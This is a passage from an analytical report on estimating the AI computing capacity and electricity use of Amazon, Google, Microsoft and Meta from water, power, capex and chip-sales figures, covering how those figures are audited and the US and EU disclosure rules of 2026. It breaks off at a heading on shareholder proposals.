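Both figures measure withdrawals, meaning all the water a site takes in, even if some later goes to a wastewater plant. Some other companies' ratios count only consumption, the water that evaporates or otherwise doesn't return, which matters when comparing companies. Amazon's *Water stewardship* page converts an industry average of 0.56 liters consumed per kilowatt-hour to 0.84 liters withdrawn, 50% more. But the difference between withdrawal and consumption can't explain the implausible result for Amazon's own figures.

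The total and the ratio may cover different sites, which could explain the mismatch. Amazon's total includes "leased, owned, and shared" data centers. According to its *AWS Customer Water Withdrawals Methodology* (2026), the company estimates cooling water for all its sites, including those that other companies operate for it. Amazon describes the ratio only as a global average for AWS data centers and doesn't specify whether it includes shared sites. Quartz reports that Amazon's accounting leaves out colocation sites, which conflicts with Amazon's description of the total but might be true of the ratio.

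Suppose the ratio covers only the sites Amazon runs, while colocation sites do a fifth of the computing and withdraw the industry average of 0.84 liters. The average across all sites is then:

80% × 0.12 + 20% × 0.84 = 0.264 liters per kWh

Dividing 9.4 billion liters by 0.264 liters per kWh gives about 36 TWh for computing equipment, an average of 4.1 GW. That is less than half the original answer. Rounding has a much smaller effect, since a true ratio between 0.115 and 0.125 would give 75 to 82 TWh in the original calculation.

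The smaller figure is closer to an estimate from capacity. Amazon was adding about 3.8 GW of power capacity a year, so the 9 GW it had in early 2026 was perhaps 6.5 GW in mid-2025. At an average draw of 71%, the equipment would have used about 40 TWh in 2025, or 46 TWh including overhead. Amazon's data centers would then have used slightly more electricity than Google's. The estimate is rough because the 71% is for AI data centers, the colocation share is from 2024, and the 3.8 GW may include more than computing equipment.

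Amazon could settle the question by publishing the kilowatt-hours it used to calculate the ratio. Without them, dividing one published figure by another is reliable only if both cover the same sites, which outsiders can't confirm here.

The water figures may be more useful for estimating growth, because a mismatch that stays the same from year to year largely cancels out. Withdrawals at the data centers Amazon owns and operates fell 2% in 2025, according to Quartz, while liters of water per kilowatt-hour fell from 0.15 to 0.12. If both changes describe the same sites, electricity used for computing at those sites rose about 22%, or between 14% and 32% after allowing for rounding. This estimate excludes growth at colocation sites.

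### How Epoch AI estimates each company's compute

Epoch AI starts from the chips that suppliers sold and divides them among the buyers. This avoids guessing the AI share of a company's electricity or capex, but it requires estimating how much each customer bought.

Nvidia discloses that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue, but not each customer's share. Epoch AI divides that half among them using outside analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, or about 21% of its data center revenue. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000 and Google 169,000.

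Epoch AI then uses capex to check the result. Analysts put Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue at about 11% in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Meta would have spent a smaller part of its capex on Nvidia equipment, which seemed unlikely when AI was driving most of the growth. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%. The table applies Epoch AI's estimated shares to Nvidia's revenue of roughly $200 billion.

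| Company | Share of Nvidia's data center revenue, 2025 | Implied spending | Portion of 2025 capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | $42 billion | 36% |
| Meta | 13% | $26 billion | 36% |
| Google | 9% | $18 billion | 20% |
| Amazon | 9% | $18 billion | 14% |

Google and Amazon also buy large numbers of their own chips, so their lower percentages don't mean they spend a smaller share of their capex on AI. Amazon's capex includes warehouses as well. For these reasons, Epoch AI finds capex more informative for Microsoft and Meta.

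To convert revenue into chips, Epoch AI assumes that hyperscalers buy the same mix of Nvidia's main chips as its other customers outside China but pay 5% to 10% less, which gets them 3% to 6% more chips per dollar than the average buyer. It then adds purchases from AMD, TPUs for Google and Trainium chips for Amazon. It runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the middle 90% of the results as its error ranges.

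By this method, Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Google owned 5 million. The five largest hyperscalers held 71% of a world total of roughly 20 million, which leaves about 7 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together. The 90% range for Google's TPUs, 3.1 to 4.5 million, doesn't account for chips that Google had bought but not yet switched on.

Google's electricity use offers a partly independent check on estimates of its AI chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Google was running the equivalent of about 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, though its later documentation gives about 3.4 million. At the efficiency Epoch estimates for OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, those chips would have used an average of 3.0 to 3.6 GW, including overhead. Google's total load was probably about 5.8 GW by then, so AI would have accounted for 52% to 62%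 of it. The share could be as low as a third if all the chips were as efficient as TPUv7s, or as high as four-fifths if they were all like H100s. The chip estimate fits within Google's electricity use in every case, so this check would reveal only a very large error.

#### From owners to users

The ranges are wider for the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta than for the parent companies' chips, because nobody outside knows how those chips are shared. Epoch AI published these estimates in September 2026, in millions of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025:

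| AI developer | Median | 90% range | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 1.3 |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because most of its computing was in two large data centers that Epoch AI tracks individually, partly with satellite images. OpenAI disclosed its power capacity. DeepMind and Meta's lab have the widest ranges, even though their parent companies publish detailed accounts and electricity totals.

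CoreWeave shows how much a little more disclosure would help. It published its GPU count and power capacity through 2024, then its power capacity every quarter in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave has 852,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of only 811,000 to 866,000. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that the running chips should have earned $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

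### Why the sources can't separate training from inference

Training and inference can use the same chips, buildings and power contracts, so companies don't need to distinguish between them in any of these documents. Suppose one data center draws a steady 90 MW to train models, while another, which runs inference to answer users' questions, draws 60 MW for 12 hours at night and 120 MW for 12 hours during the day. Each would use 788,400 MWh a year.

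A data center's use can also change while its equipment stays the same. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. The chips and their cost did not change, and the site's yearly electricity use could also stay the same whether Anthropic trained or ran models there.

Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but this doesn't provide the split either. Cloud customers can train their own models on that half, and Google uses some of it to run Gemini for businesses. The other half includes DeepMind's training and the systems that choose ads. Epoch AI considers it "quite unclear" whether hyperscalers use more AI compute for cloud customers, their own labs or their other products.

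Epoch AI gives an even split between research and inference for OpenAI in 2025, based on reported figures about OpenAI rather than the hyperscalers' filings. The research half covers experiments as well as the training of finished models. Anyone who applied the same split to Microsoft or Google would be assuming that those companies' customers and products use chips the way OpenAI does.

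## Who checks the figures

Some of the companies' figures have been fully audited, some have had a lighter review, and some have had no outside check. The most detailed figures about data centers tend to get the least checking.

| Level of checking | Examples | What the checker concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Annual capital spending, property, depreciation and lease liabilities | The accounts are fair in all material respects |
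| Limited assurance | Total electricity at Microsoft, Google and Meta; Amazon's emissions and renewable percentage | Nothing came up that would require a material change |
| None | Microsoft's table of electricity by location, most gigawatt announcements, remarks on earnings calls | Nothing |

The rules require only that an accounting firm review American companies' quarterly accounts, which is less thorough than an audit. Companies normally label these accounts "unaudited", as Meta does for the first quarter of 2026. Auditors will check capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in the quarter to September 2026 only as part of the annual total, in early 2027.

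### What an audit establishes

An audit gives investors good reason to believe that a company owns the equipment it reports and paid roughly what it says. Auditors pick items from the company's asset register, compare them with invoices and contracts, and may visit sites to check that the machines exist. They recalculate depreciation and judge whether the assumed lifetimes are reasonable. At large companies they also give an opinion on the internal controls meant to prevent errors.

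Auditors check the accounting value of equipment. A $30,000 accelerator depreciated evenly over six years has a book value of $15,000 after three, regardless of its resale price or how much work it does.

The published accounts then add that accelerator to billions of dollars of other equipment. A company's own register may list each server and its location, and the auditor may have tested that register, but readers see only the total, divided into a few types of property and, at most, by country. The accounts don't show how many chips the company has, which buildings house them or whether the chips are used to train models.

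Auditors look for material errors, those large enough to affect an investor's decisions. A common starting point for that threshold is 5% of pre-tax profit. For a company with $100 billion in pre-tax profit, this is $5 billion, enough to buy 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs at $50,000 each. Auditors test at lower thresholds, so they would probably find an error that large, but an audit opinion is no guarantee that the figures are accurate to within a few thousand chips.

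### What the reviewers did

Environmental figures get limited assurance, which takes much less work. The accounting firm Deloitte reviewed the first section of Microsoft's fact sheet and signed its letter on 9 July 2026. Its staff mainly asked questions and made analytical comparisons. For a selection of figures, they also checked the arithmetic, compared the numbers with underlying records or watched how Microsoft collects its data.

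Ernst & Young's letter to Alphabet, dated 22 June 2026, describes similar work, including analytical procedures, inquiries and learning how the company's data systems produce the figures. Both firms say this gives "substantially lower" assurance than a full examination would have. They conclude only that they are not aware of any material changes the figures need, which is weaker than an auditor's statement that accounts are fair.

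In an analytical comparison, a reviewer checks a reported figure against what they would expect. If a 100 MW site reported 876,000 MWh one year and twice that the next, with no new equipment, the reviewer would ask why. This method is much less likely to reveal a site that the company left off its list, because there is no odd number to notice.

The letters don't give a threshold for a material error in electricity use. If the threshold were 5%, Google's total could be wrong by 2.2 TWh, enough to run about 190,000 of its newest TPUs for a year.

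The companies choose which environmental figures to submit for review, and they hire and pay the reviewers. These reviewers are also their longtime financial auditors, Deloitte for Microsoft and Ernst & Young for the other three. A reviewer who already knows the business may spot errors more easily, but the arrangement also gives the firm a second source of fees from the same client.

### What each review covers

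The reviewed part of Microsoft's fact sheet includes its total electricity use for the year to June 2025, but not the breakdown by world region or the table by location. The regional figures add up to the reviewed total, so an error in one region would require an opposite error in another. The location table can't be checked this way, because it covers only data centers Microsoft owns and Microsoft doesn't publish a reviewed total for those.

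Alphabet submits more detail. Ernst & Young reviewed schedules that list 42.4 TWh of electricity for Google's data centers and 1.2 TWh for its offices and other facilities, as well as water use at 40 named data center locations. The schedules don't break down electricity by site. Microsoft has electricity figures by site, but nobody outside the company has reviewed them.

Ernst & Young signed a letter on 27 August 2025 covering Meta's emissions, energy and water in 2024. The schedule lists electricity as 66.3 million gigajoules, equal to the 18.4 TWh Meta reports. Meta describes the review as covering "select environmental metrics". The energy metrics are company-wide totals, so the review seems not to cover the figures for individual data centers. The 24.9 TWh estimate for 2025 builds on this reviewed total.

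Amazon lists five assurance statements for 2025: two on renewable energy, two on emissions and one on environmental certificates. None covers water or PUE. Ernst & Young's review of the company's renewable energy covers only the 100% match.

A second firm, Apex, has worked for Amazon. Apex's *Verification Opinion Declaration* covers Amazon's Scope 3 greenhouse gas emissions in 2024. Apex's *Independent Assurance Statement* covers the tool that AWS uses to divide its water withdrawals among customers. Apex validated the tool's method, which is different from checking how much water the data centers withdrew.

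#### Two methods, both acceptable

Passing a review doesn't make two companies' figures comparable. The reviewers warn in their letters that different acceptable methods can give materially different results. For leased data centers, for example, Google puts the landlords' overhead in Scope 3, while Meta, judging by its reviewed schedule, almost certainly puts it in Scope 2.

Meta reports 24,950 tonnes of emissions in the Scope 3 category for leased assets, equivalent to about 77,000 MWh of electricity at the average emissions of the grids it uses. Its leased data centers used 3.1 million MWh in 2024. If their PUE was 1.25, about 620,000 MWh of that was overhead, so most of the overhead must be in Scope 2. Microsoft also states that it includes leased assets in Scopes 1 and 2, though it doesn't mention overhead by name. Ernst & Young gave both Alphabet and Meta clean conclusions, although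 their methods differ.

### Estimated electricity

The reviewed figures include some electricity that was never metered or whose meter readings the company never saw. In those cases, Google estimates electricity use from floor area, and Microsoft estimates it from a site's capacity in megawatts. Amazon uses meter readings and bills where it has them, and otherwise estimates from what a facility spent on electricity or from similar facilities. For data centers, it uses data from similar operations and adjusts for differences in equipment efficiency.

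If a company estimates a site's electricity use from its capacity, analysts can't use that estimate to verify the capacity. Suppose Microsoft has no meter reading for a 100 MW site and assumes that it runs at 60% of capacity. It would report 525,600 MWh for the year. An analyst who also assumes 60% would calculate a capacity of 100 MW from that figure and might think the electricity data had confirmed the site's size. If the site was full of busy accelerators and ran at 80%, it used 700,800 MWh, and the reported figure is 25% too low.

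Water figures can be circular in the same way. Where Microsoft lacks data on a data center's water withdrawals, it estimates them from the site's electricity use and type of cooling. Using that estimate to check the electricity figure would only recover Microsoft's assumption. Meta estimates the water consumed in generating its electricity, and Harder reports that this rose 37% in 2025, close to the 35% rise in electricity use. The water estimate depends heavily on electricity use, so the two growth rates are not independent evidence.

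Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon don't disclose what share of their electricity use they estimated. Gaps in the data are most likely at leased sites, because the landlord often controls the meter. Microsoft depends on leased sites the most.

### Revised figures

Companies also change figures they have already published. Microsoft has recalculated its water use for every year back to the year ended June 2020, partly because better data collection turned up volumes it had never reported. Apex had given limited assurance on the original water totals for the first of those years, and Deloitte had reviewed the totals for the next four. Limited assurance evidently didn't catch the unreported water. The fact sheet doesn't show the old values beside the new ones, so readers need earlier editions to see how large the correction was.

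Deloitte reviews only the latest year of Microsoft's figures and gives no assurance on changes to earlier years, so a revised figure is unreviewed even though the original was reviewed. A growth rate can therefore compare a reviewed figure with an unreviewed one. Microsoft marks revisions in footnotes, and its electricity table has no such footnotes, so the 24% growth in electricity use probably isn't affected.

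Amazon recalculated its emissions for 2022 to 2025 using an updated method, but the same table still shows 2019 to 2021 under the old one. The total falls from 71.5 million tonnes in 2021 to 65.4 million in 2022, and some of that fall may come from the change in method.

### The leaked Amazon records

Internal Amazon records allow a rare check on outsiders' estimates of its data centers. SourceMaterial's *Amazon's hidden data centres* (2025) reports that Amazon used 924 data centers in more than 50 countries in 2023. Industry estimates had ranged from 100 to 475. A public listing showed four Amazon data centers in Germany, while the records showed 50. In Mumbai, Amazon's website lists three "availability zones", each with one or more data centers, while the records showed 16 data centers there in 2024.

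Rented space probably explains most of the gap. Amazon leased space from 180 partners, and outside the United States it usually rents whole facilities or racks of servers in shared ones. Its colocation sites used more than 7.8 TWh in 2023, an average load of about 890 MW.

Amazon spokeswoman Kylee Yonas replied by defending the company's efficiency and renewable energy purchases. In her quoted reply, she neither confirmed nor disputed the count.

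The number of sites is a poor measure of computing power because many sites are small. The German sites used at least 1.3 TWh, an average of about 3 MW each. Their combined average power was roughly the same as that of the data centers Microsoft owns in Dublin. Some of the 924 sites may be a few racks in another company's building, which other lists wouldn't count as an Amazon data center.

The leak also doesn't show that Amazon left these sites out of its reported emissions. Amazon includes colocated equipment in its reporting boundary, so the reviewed figures may have included the sites' electricity use. Outsiders couldn't tell, because Amazon published neither its total electricity use in megawatt-hours nor a list of sites.

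#### A second look at Amazon's electricity

If colocation sites provide a fifth of Amazon's computing and use as much electricity per unit of computing as its other sites, all of its data centers used about 39 TWh in 2023. If the colocation sites have a PUE of 1.5 and Amazon's own have 1.15, the total falls to about 32 TWh. If these totals grew 22% a year, the rate Amazon's water figures suggest for its own sites in 2025, they would reach 47 to 58 TWh in 2025. An estimate based on Amazon's capacity gave 46 TWh.

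A footnote in Ernst & Young's review of Amazon's emissions gives location-based Scope 2 emissions of 21.82 million tonnes for 2025, almost six times the market-based figure in Amazon's main table. The footnote is part of the schedule, but the figure isn't among the reported values, so it is unclear whether Ernst & Young's conclusion covers it.

Dividing Amazon's 21.82 million tonnes by the average emissions per MWh of the grids that Google and Microsoft use gives an estimate of 63 to 67 TWh of electricity for the whole company. The same method overestimated Google's electricity use by 7%. Amazon's grids may be dirtier or cleaner than either company's, and an average of 0.30 to 0.40 tonnes per MWh would give 55 to 73 TWh.

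The estimates are reasonably consistent. If Amazon used 63 to 67 TWh in total and its data centers used 47 to 58 TWh, between 5 and 20 TWh is left for warehouses, shops, offices and vehicle charging. Amazon's data centers therefore probably used more electricity in 2025 than Google's 42.4 TWh, though how much more is uncertain.

### Images, permits and meters

Leaks are rare, so most outside checks rely on what people can photograph or what a public body has on file.

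**Satellite images** show when a building goes up and how much cooling equipment is on or around it. That equipment limits how much heat the site can remove, so it indicates how much power the computers can use. Images are one reason Epoch AI's range for SpaceXAI is so narrow. They would have helped much less with Amazon in Germany, where the average site is too small for satellites to detect reliably. Images also can't show which chips are inside.

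**Thermal images** can show whether equipment is running. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, photographed 35 gas turbines at xAI's data center in Memphis. The city's mayor said only 15, the number in xAI's permit application, were in use. Thermal images then showed heat coming from 33. An estimate of the site's power supply based only on the application would have missed more than half of the turbines.

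**Permits and regulators' decisions** can show that a project is further along than a company's report suggests. In its latest sustainability report, Meta says it may turn to natural gas plants when utilities can't supply power fast enough, but Harder points out that such projects are already under way. Ohio regulators have approved a 200 MW gas plant dedicated to Meta's data centers, and the research firm Cleanview has identified a 521 MW project under construction for Meta in Utah. Together they could generate power equal to about a quarter of Meta's average load in 2025. Permits for buildings and backup generators can add floor areas, dates and equipment ratings, but companies often install more backup capacity than their computers need.

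**Utility records** are the most direct check on electricity use, but utilities rarely publish a single customer's consumption. National totals can still rule out some errors. Ireland's Central Statistics Office publishes the metered consumption of all the country's data centers, which was about 7 TWh in 2024. Microsoft reports that the data centers it owns in Dublin used 1.3 TWh in the year to June 2025, a believable 19% of that total. This comparison would reveal a figure several times too high, but not one wrong by a third.

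**Local water records** have filled a gap in Google's reporting. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued *The Oregonian* in 2021 to avoid releasing records of the company's water use. It dropped the case the next year and released them. Google's use had nearly tripled in five years and made up more than a quarter of the city's water use.

Google now includes The Dalles in its reviewed schedule, with 654.3 million gallons withdrawn in 2025 and 469.0 million consumed. The city's meters measure water delivered, so they should be compared with withdrawals. Using consumption would make Google's figure look 28% too low.

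Even perfect water records are a poor guide to a site's computing power. Microsoft's data centers in Phoenix used 27% less electricity than those in Dublin but withdrew about 55 times as much water, mainly because of differences in climate and cooling. Water records are more useful for checking whether a company reports honestly about a site.

### False statements and silence

American law gives executives strong reasons not to put false numbers in securities filings. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify every quarterly and annual report, and certifying one they know to be false is a crime. Investors who lose money because of a misleading statement can sue. The auditor would also have a good chance of finding out if a company reported billions of dollars of servers that didn't exist.

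Sustainability reports carry less legal risk than financial filings. The rules against misleading investors can apply to them too, but executives don't certify them in the same way. Microsoft says its fact sheet is "for informational purposes only" and invokes the legal protection for forward-looking statements. That protection covers forecasts, such as a date for reaching a climate goal, but wouldn't excuse a false figure for last year's electricity use.

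Companies face much less legal risk for leaving something out than for misstating it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out, but not over a pure omission. A company that announces a gigawatt of new capacity knowing that half of it has no electricity supply may have told a half-truth. If it says nothing about its capacity, it generally avoids that risk unless another rule requires disclosure.

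This gives companies a reason to publish less, since they may have to defend every extra number. Amazon had never published a count of its data centers, so the leaked records didn't contradict any official figure. A former employee wrote to the Federal Trade Commission in 2024, arguing that undisclosed sites could conceal a monopoly in cloud computing, but SourceMaterial reports that the commission didn't open an anti-monopoly investigation.

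Analysts can therefore put a lot of trust in the $128.3 billion Amazon reported in capital spending for 2025, but they have no grounds to assume that a data center doesn't exist just because Amazon hasn't mentioned it.

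## What the law requires companies to publish

American law requires hyperscalers to publish their spending but not their electricity use. Microsoft, Google and Meta could legally stop publishing their electricity totals next year, along with Microsoft's table of locations and Meta's list of data centers. Executives also disclose gigawatt figures voluntarily on earnings calls. Newer rules cover some of this information, but most either require totals the companies already publish or keep the details from the public.

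| Rule | Who reports | What | How often | Public? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Companies with public shares | Company-wide accounts, including capex and leases | Quarterly | Yes | In force, with a half-yearly option proposed |
| SEC climate rule | Most public companies | Climate risks, and some Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Yearly | Yes | Never took effect |
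| California's SB 253 | US companies with revenue above $1 billion that do business in California | Company-wide Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Yearly | Yes | First reports due 10 November 2026 |
| EU data center database | Data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment | Energy, water and capacity by site | Yearly | National and EU totals only | In force |
| EU sustainability reporting | Large companies, including some foreign groups | Company-wide environmental and social data | Yearly | Yes | Narrowed in 2026; foreign groups start with 2028 |
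| Form EIA-872 | US data centers of at least 1 MW | Energy use and equipment by site | Yearly | Aggregate statistics only | Proposed |
| Change to Form EIA-861 | US utilities | Electricity sold to data centers | Yearly | Probably, by utility | Law signed 3 December 2026 |

### Materiality

Securities rules require every company to report some items, such as the cash it paid for property, its depreciation and its lease liabilities. Beyond those, a company mostly has to disclose what is material. Under the Supreme Court's test, information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

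A fact that would be material at a small company may not be at a hyperscaler. At $70 per MWh, Google's 43.6 TWh of electricity would cost about $3.1 billion a year, or 3% of pre-tax profit for a company earning $100 billion. That is below the 5% that auditors commonly use as a starting point for judging materiality. A power shortage that held back the cloud business could still be material, but a company can usually warn investors of that risk without disclosing how much electricity it uses.

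A contract can be material to the supplier but not to the customer. Accounting rules require a company to disclose when one customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, so CoreWeave had to reveal how heavily it depended on Microsoft. Microsoft did not have to report its payments to CoreWeave separately.

Accounting rules also require companies to report results for each main business segment. Amazon's annual report divides additions to property and equipment among its segments, including AWS, but the AWS figure combines chips with buildings.

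### The SEC's abandoned climate rule

In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that would have required companies to include climate information in their annual filings. Larger companies would have had to report their Scope 1 and 2 emissions if these were material. The final version left out the emissions of suppliers and customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *SEC proposes rolling back controversial Biden climate disclosure rules* (2026). The SEC paused the rule a month after adopting it because of legal challenges, and stopped defending it in March 2025, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule* (2026).

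The SEC now wants to withdraw the rule entirely. It invited comments on its proposal, *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), until 3 August. *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Risk Disclosure Rule* (Dewey, 2026) describes the legal argument that required disclosures should resemble the items Congress listed in the securities laws of the 1930s. Companies don't have to comply with the rule, whether or not the SEC completes the withdrawal.

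Losing the rule makes little difference to estimates of how many chips the companies have. It required companies to disclose emissions, which all four publish anyway, but not electricity use in megawatt-hours. It would mainly have given the emissions figures the legal weight of a securities filing. Older disclosure duties remain, and Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) lists several, including risk factors and management's discussion of results. These require climate information only where it matters to the business.

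### Half-yearly accounts

An SEC proposal from May 2026 could do more damage by letting companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report. Every company that now files quarterly reports could choose this, whatever its size, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026). A company would make the choice each year by checking a box on its annual report, as Orrick's *SEC proposes elective semiannual reporting option for public companies* (2026) explains.

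Large companies that chose semi-annual reporting would have 40 days after the first half to file their report, according to American Legal Blogger's *SEC Proposes Optional Semi-Annual Reporting Regime* (2026). The second half would appear only in the annual report. For a company on a calendar year, money spent on servers in July could stay out of the filings until about 1 March, instead of the current deadline of about 9 November. Outsiders would also no longer see each quarter separately. A company that spent $30 billion in one quarter and $60 billion in the next would report only the $90 billion total, so readers couldn't tell that its spending had doubled.

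Companies might keep issuing quarterly earnings releases, as Bloomberg Government's *SEC Unveils Plan to Let Companies Move to Semiannual Reports* (2026) points out. Those releases would probably include capex but could omit the notes. A quarterly filing, for example, is the source for the $29.1 billion of equipment that Alphabet had received but not paid for.

Investors' groups oppose the SEC's plan to scale back quarterly reporting. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reports that the CFA Institute and others warned it would widen information gaps and raise costs. Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, counted more than 170,000 original comment letters by 8 August and found that 99.5% opposed the plan, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. The plan was still a proposal in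 the autumn.

### California's emissions law

California's SB 253 requires large companies to publish their emissions every year under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, according to Linklaters' *California SB 253 CARB defers first year reporting deadline to November 10* (2026). WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026) reports that the state's detailed regulation took effect on 12 October 2026. That was only four weeks before the first reporting deadline, 10 November.

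The first round of reporting covers Scope 1 and 2 emissions, which the four hyperscalers already calculate. Parent companies can file a single consolidated report, according to Sidley's *SB 253/SB 261 Update* (2026), so Amazon doesn't have to report emissions from its data centers separately from those of its delivery vans. Fenwick's *10 Things Companies Need to Know About California's SB 253* (2026) describes an exception for companies that weren't yet collecting emissions data, but it doesn't apply to the hyperscalers, which have published theirs for years.

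The law could help most with Amazon. Under the Protocol, a full report from Amazon should include its location-based Scope 2 emissions every year. That figure now appears in a footnote to Ernst & Young's review, which Amazon could quietly drop. A fixed deadline may also make companies publish figures sooner. Meta's environmental report came out nine days after California's reports were due.

On 9 November a federal appeals court let SB 253's Scope 1 and 2 requirements stand for now but found that its Scope 3 requirement, due to start in 2027, probably violates the First Amendment. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court treated a company's own emissions as facts about its business, comparable to a product warning for investors. The court considered Scope 3 emissions too remote from the reporting company's operations because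 they depend on what other companies and customers do. A lower court must now decide whether the Scope 3 requirement can be removed from the law. If it can't, all of SB 253 could be struck down.

The California law's Scope 3 requirement, which includes capital goods, is the part most closely connected to new computing and the least likely to survive. If it did survive, the capital goods figure it requires would be company-wide, and Amazon and Microsoft already publish that.

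### Europe's confidential database

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report each site to a European database by 15 May every year. They must report the site's total energy use, the energy that reaches the computing equipment, the installed power of that equipment and the site's water use. An official with access to the database could calculate each data center's average computing load without guessing its PUE or how full it is.

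The regulation that governs the database requires the European Commission and national governments to keep figures for individual data centers confidential and publish only totals. The directive also requires operators to publish much of the information themselves, but it exempts trade and business secrets. The reporting threshold is low enough to include sites like the small German ones in Amazon's leaked records. However, a national total would combine their figures with those of other data centers, and the landlord might report for a shared building.

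Reports under the EU's sustainability reporting rules, by contrast, are public but cover a whole company. A 2026 law limited the rules to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in sales. Foreign groups with more than €450 million of sales in the EU, and a large enough subsidiary or branch there, must publish a report in 2029 covering 2028.

The EU's reporting standard for European companies requires them to disclose total energy use in megawatt-hours where the topic is material. If the standard for foreign groups keeps that requirement, Amazon would have to publish the total it now leaves out. The other three companies already publish the figure voluntarily and would then be required to do so.

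### American energy surveys

The US government has no measured total for data center electricity either. Its main estimate comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects that data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of American electricity, with scenarios from 9.5% to 15.3%. The projection is based on expected shipments of computing equipment and a model of how much electricity each device uses. Testing a chip count against this estimate would therefore partly mean comparing one set of shipment figures with another.

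On 27 November 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency, proposed Form EIA-872, an annual survey that would directly measure electricity use at data centers with at least 1 MW of designed computing capacity. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA expects 1,400 responses a year and plans to run the first survey in 2027, covering 2026. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling would count as a facility, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). Comments are open until 26 January 2027.

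The notice doesn't specify whether companies would have to answer. EIA had told senators that its voluntary pilots were meant to find questions suitable for a mandatory survey. For those pilots, EIA (2026) identified 196 companies in three regions and planned to ask each about at least one data center. The topics included electricity, servers and cooling.

EIA would publish the results only in aggregate, under a 2018 law that protects the confidentiality of statistical surveys. That law also generally limits the data to statistical purposes, so another agency couldn't use a company's answers to check whether the company had passed a compute threshold. The survey's value for counting chips depends on its questions. A national count of accelerators would directly test estimates like Epoch AI's, even without company names, while a national electricity total would give only an upper limit on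 the chips all companies combined could be running.

In an earlier attempt in early 2024, EIA ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use but skipped the usual comment period. Miners sued, and the agency withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. Uptime Institute had expected a similar mandatory survey of data centers, including a count of installed equipment, as early as 2024, but nearly three years later EIA is still at the comment stage.

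#### Electricity sold to data centers

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act may produce more useful public data. President Trump signed it on 3 December 2026, according to *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026). Judging by a fact sheet cited in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026), utilities will have to report their electricity sales to data centers separately. 商傳媒 reports that the EIA must change its Form 861 to include computing sites.

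EIA already publishes Form 861 sales figures for individual utilities, so this change could reveal more than the new survey. If a rural utility reported selling 1.2 TWh to data centers in a year and was known to serve only one, that site's average load would be 137 MW. EIA might withhold such a figure to protect the customer, and in places like Northern Virginia one utility's total would combine many companies. The figures could also omit power from plants behind the meter.

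The definition of a data center will also matter. *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026) describes an amendment that would exempt sites mainly providing internet or communications services from the act's rule on grid costs. The Senate passed it on 3 December, and the House may vote on 8 December. The environmental law group Earthjustice thinks the exemption could extend to cloud services and AI inference. If EIA used the same definition for Form 861, the new category could omit much of the computing it seems designed to measure.

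Grid operators are collecting their own data. Federal regulators recently approved a plan for utilities in PJM to list customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads, 商傳媒 reports. The Energy Department wants to track whether each project opens or is delayed, reduced or canceled, so that the right customers pay for new power plants, according to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026), which covers the department's October filing. Such a record would help remove speculative requests from forecasts. It would help outsiders only if PJM published it, and a 50 MW threshold would miss many small leased sites.

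#### State laws

States differ in what they require companies to disclose and to whom. A 2025 Texas law requires customers seeking 75 MW or more to tell the utility about similar requests elsewhere in Texas, which should reduce double counting in the state's forecasts. Outsiders benefit only indirectly, because the information goes to the utility. Utah's disclosure law for large data centers covers water use, which is a poor guide to computing power. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a water reporting bill in October 2025, saying he was reluctant to impose rigid requirements without understanding their full effect on businesses.

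### Shareholder proposals at Amazon and Meta

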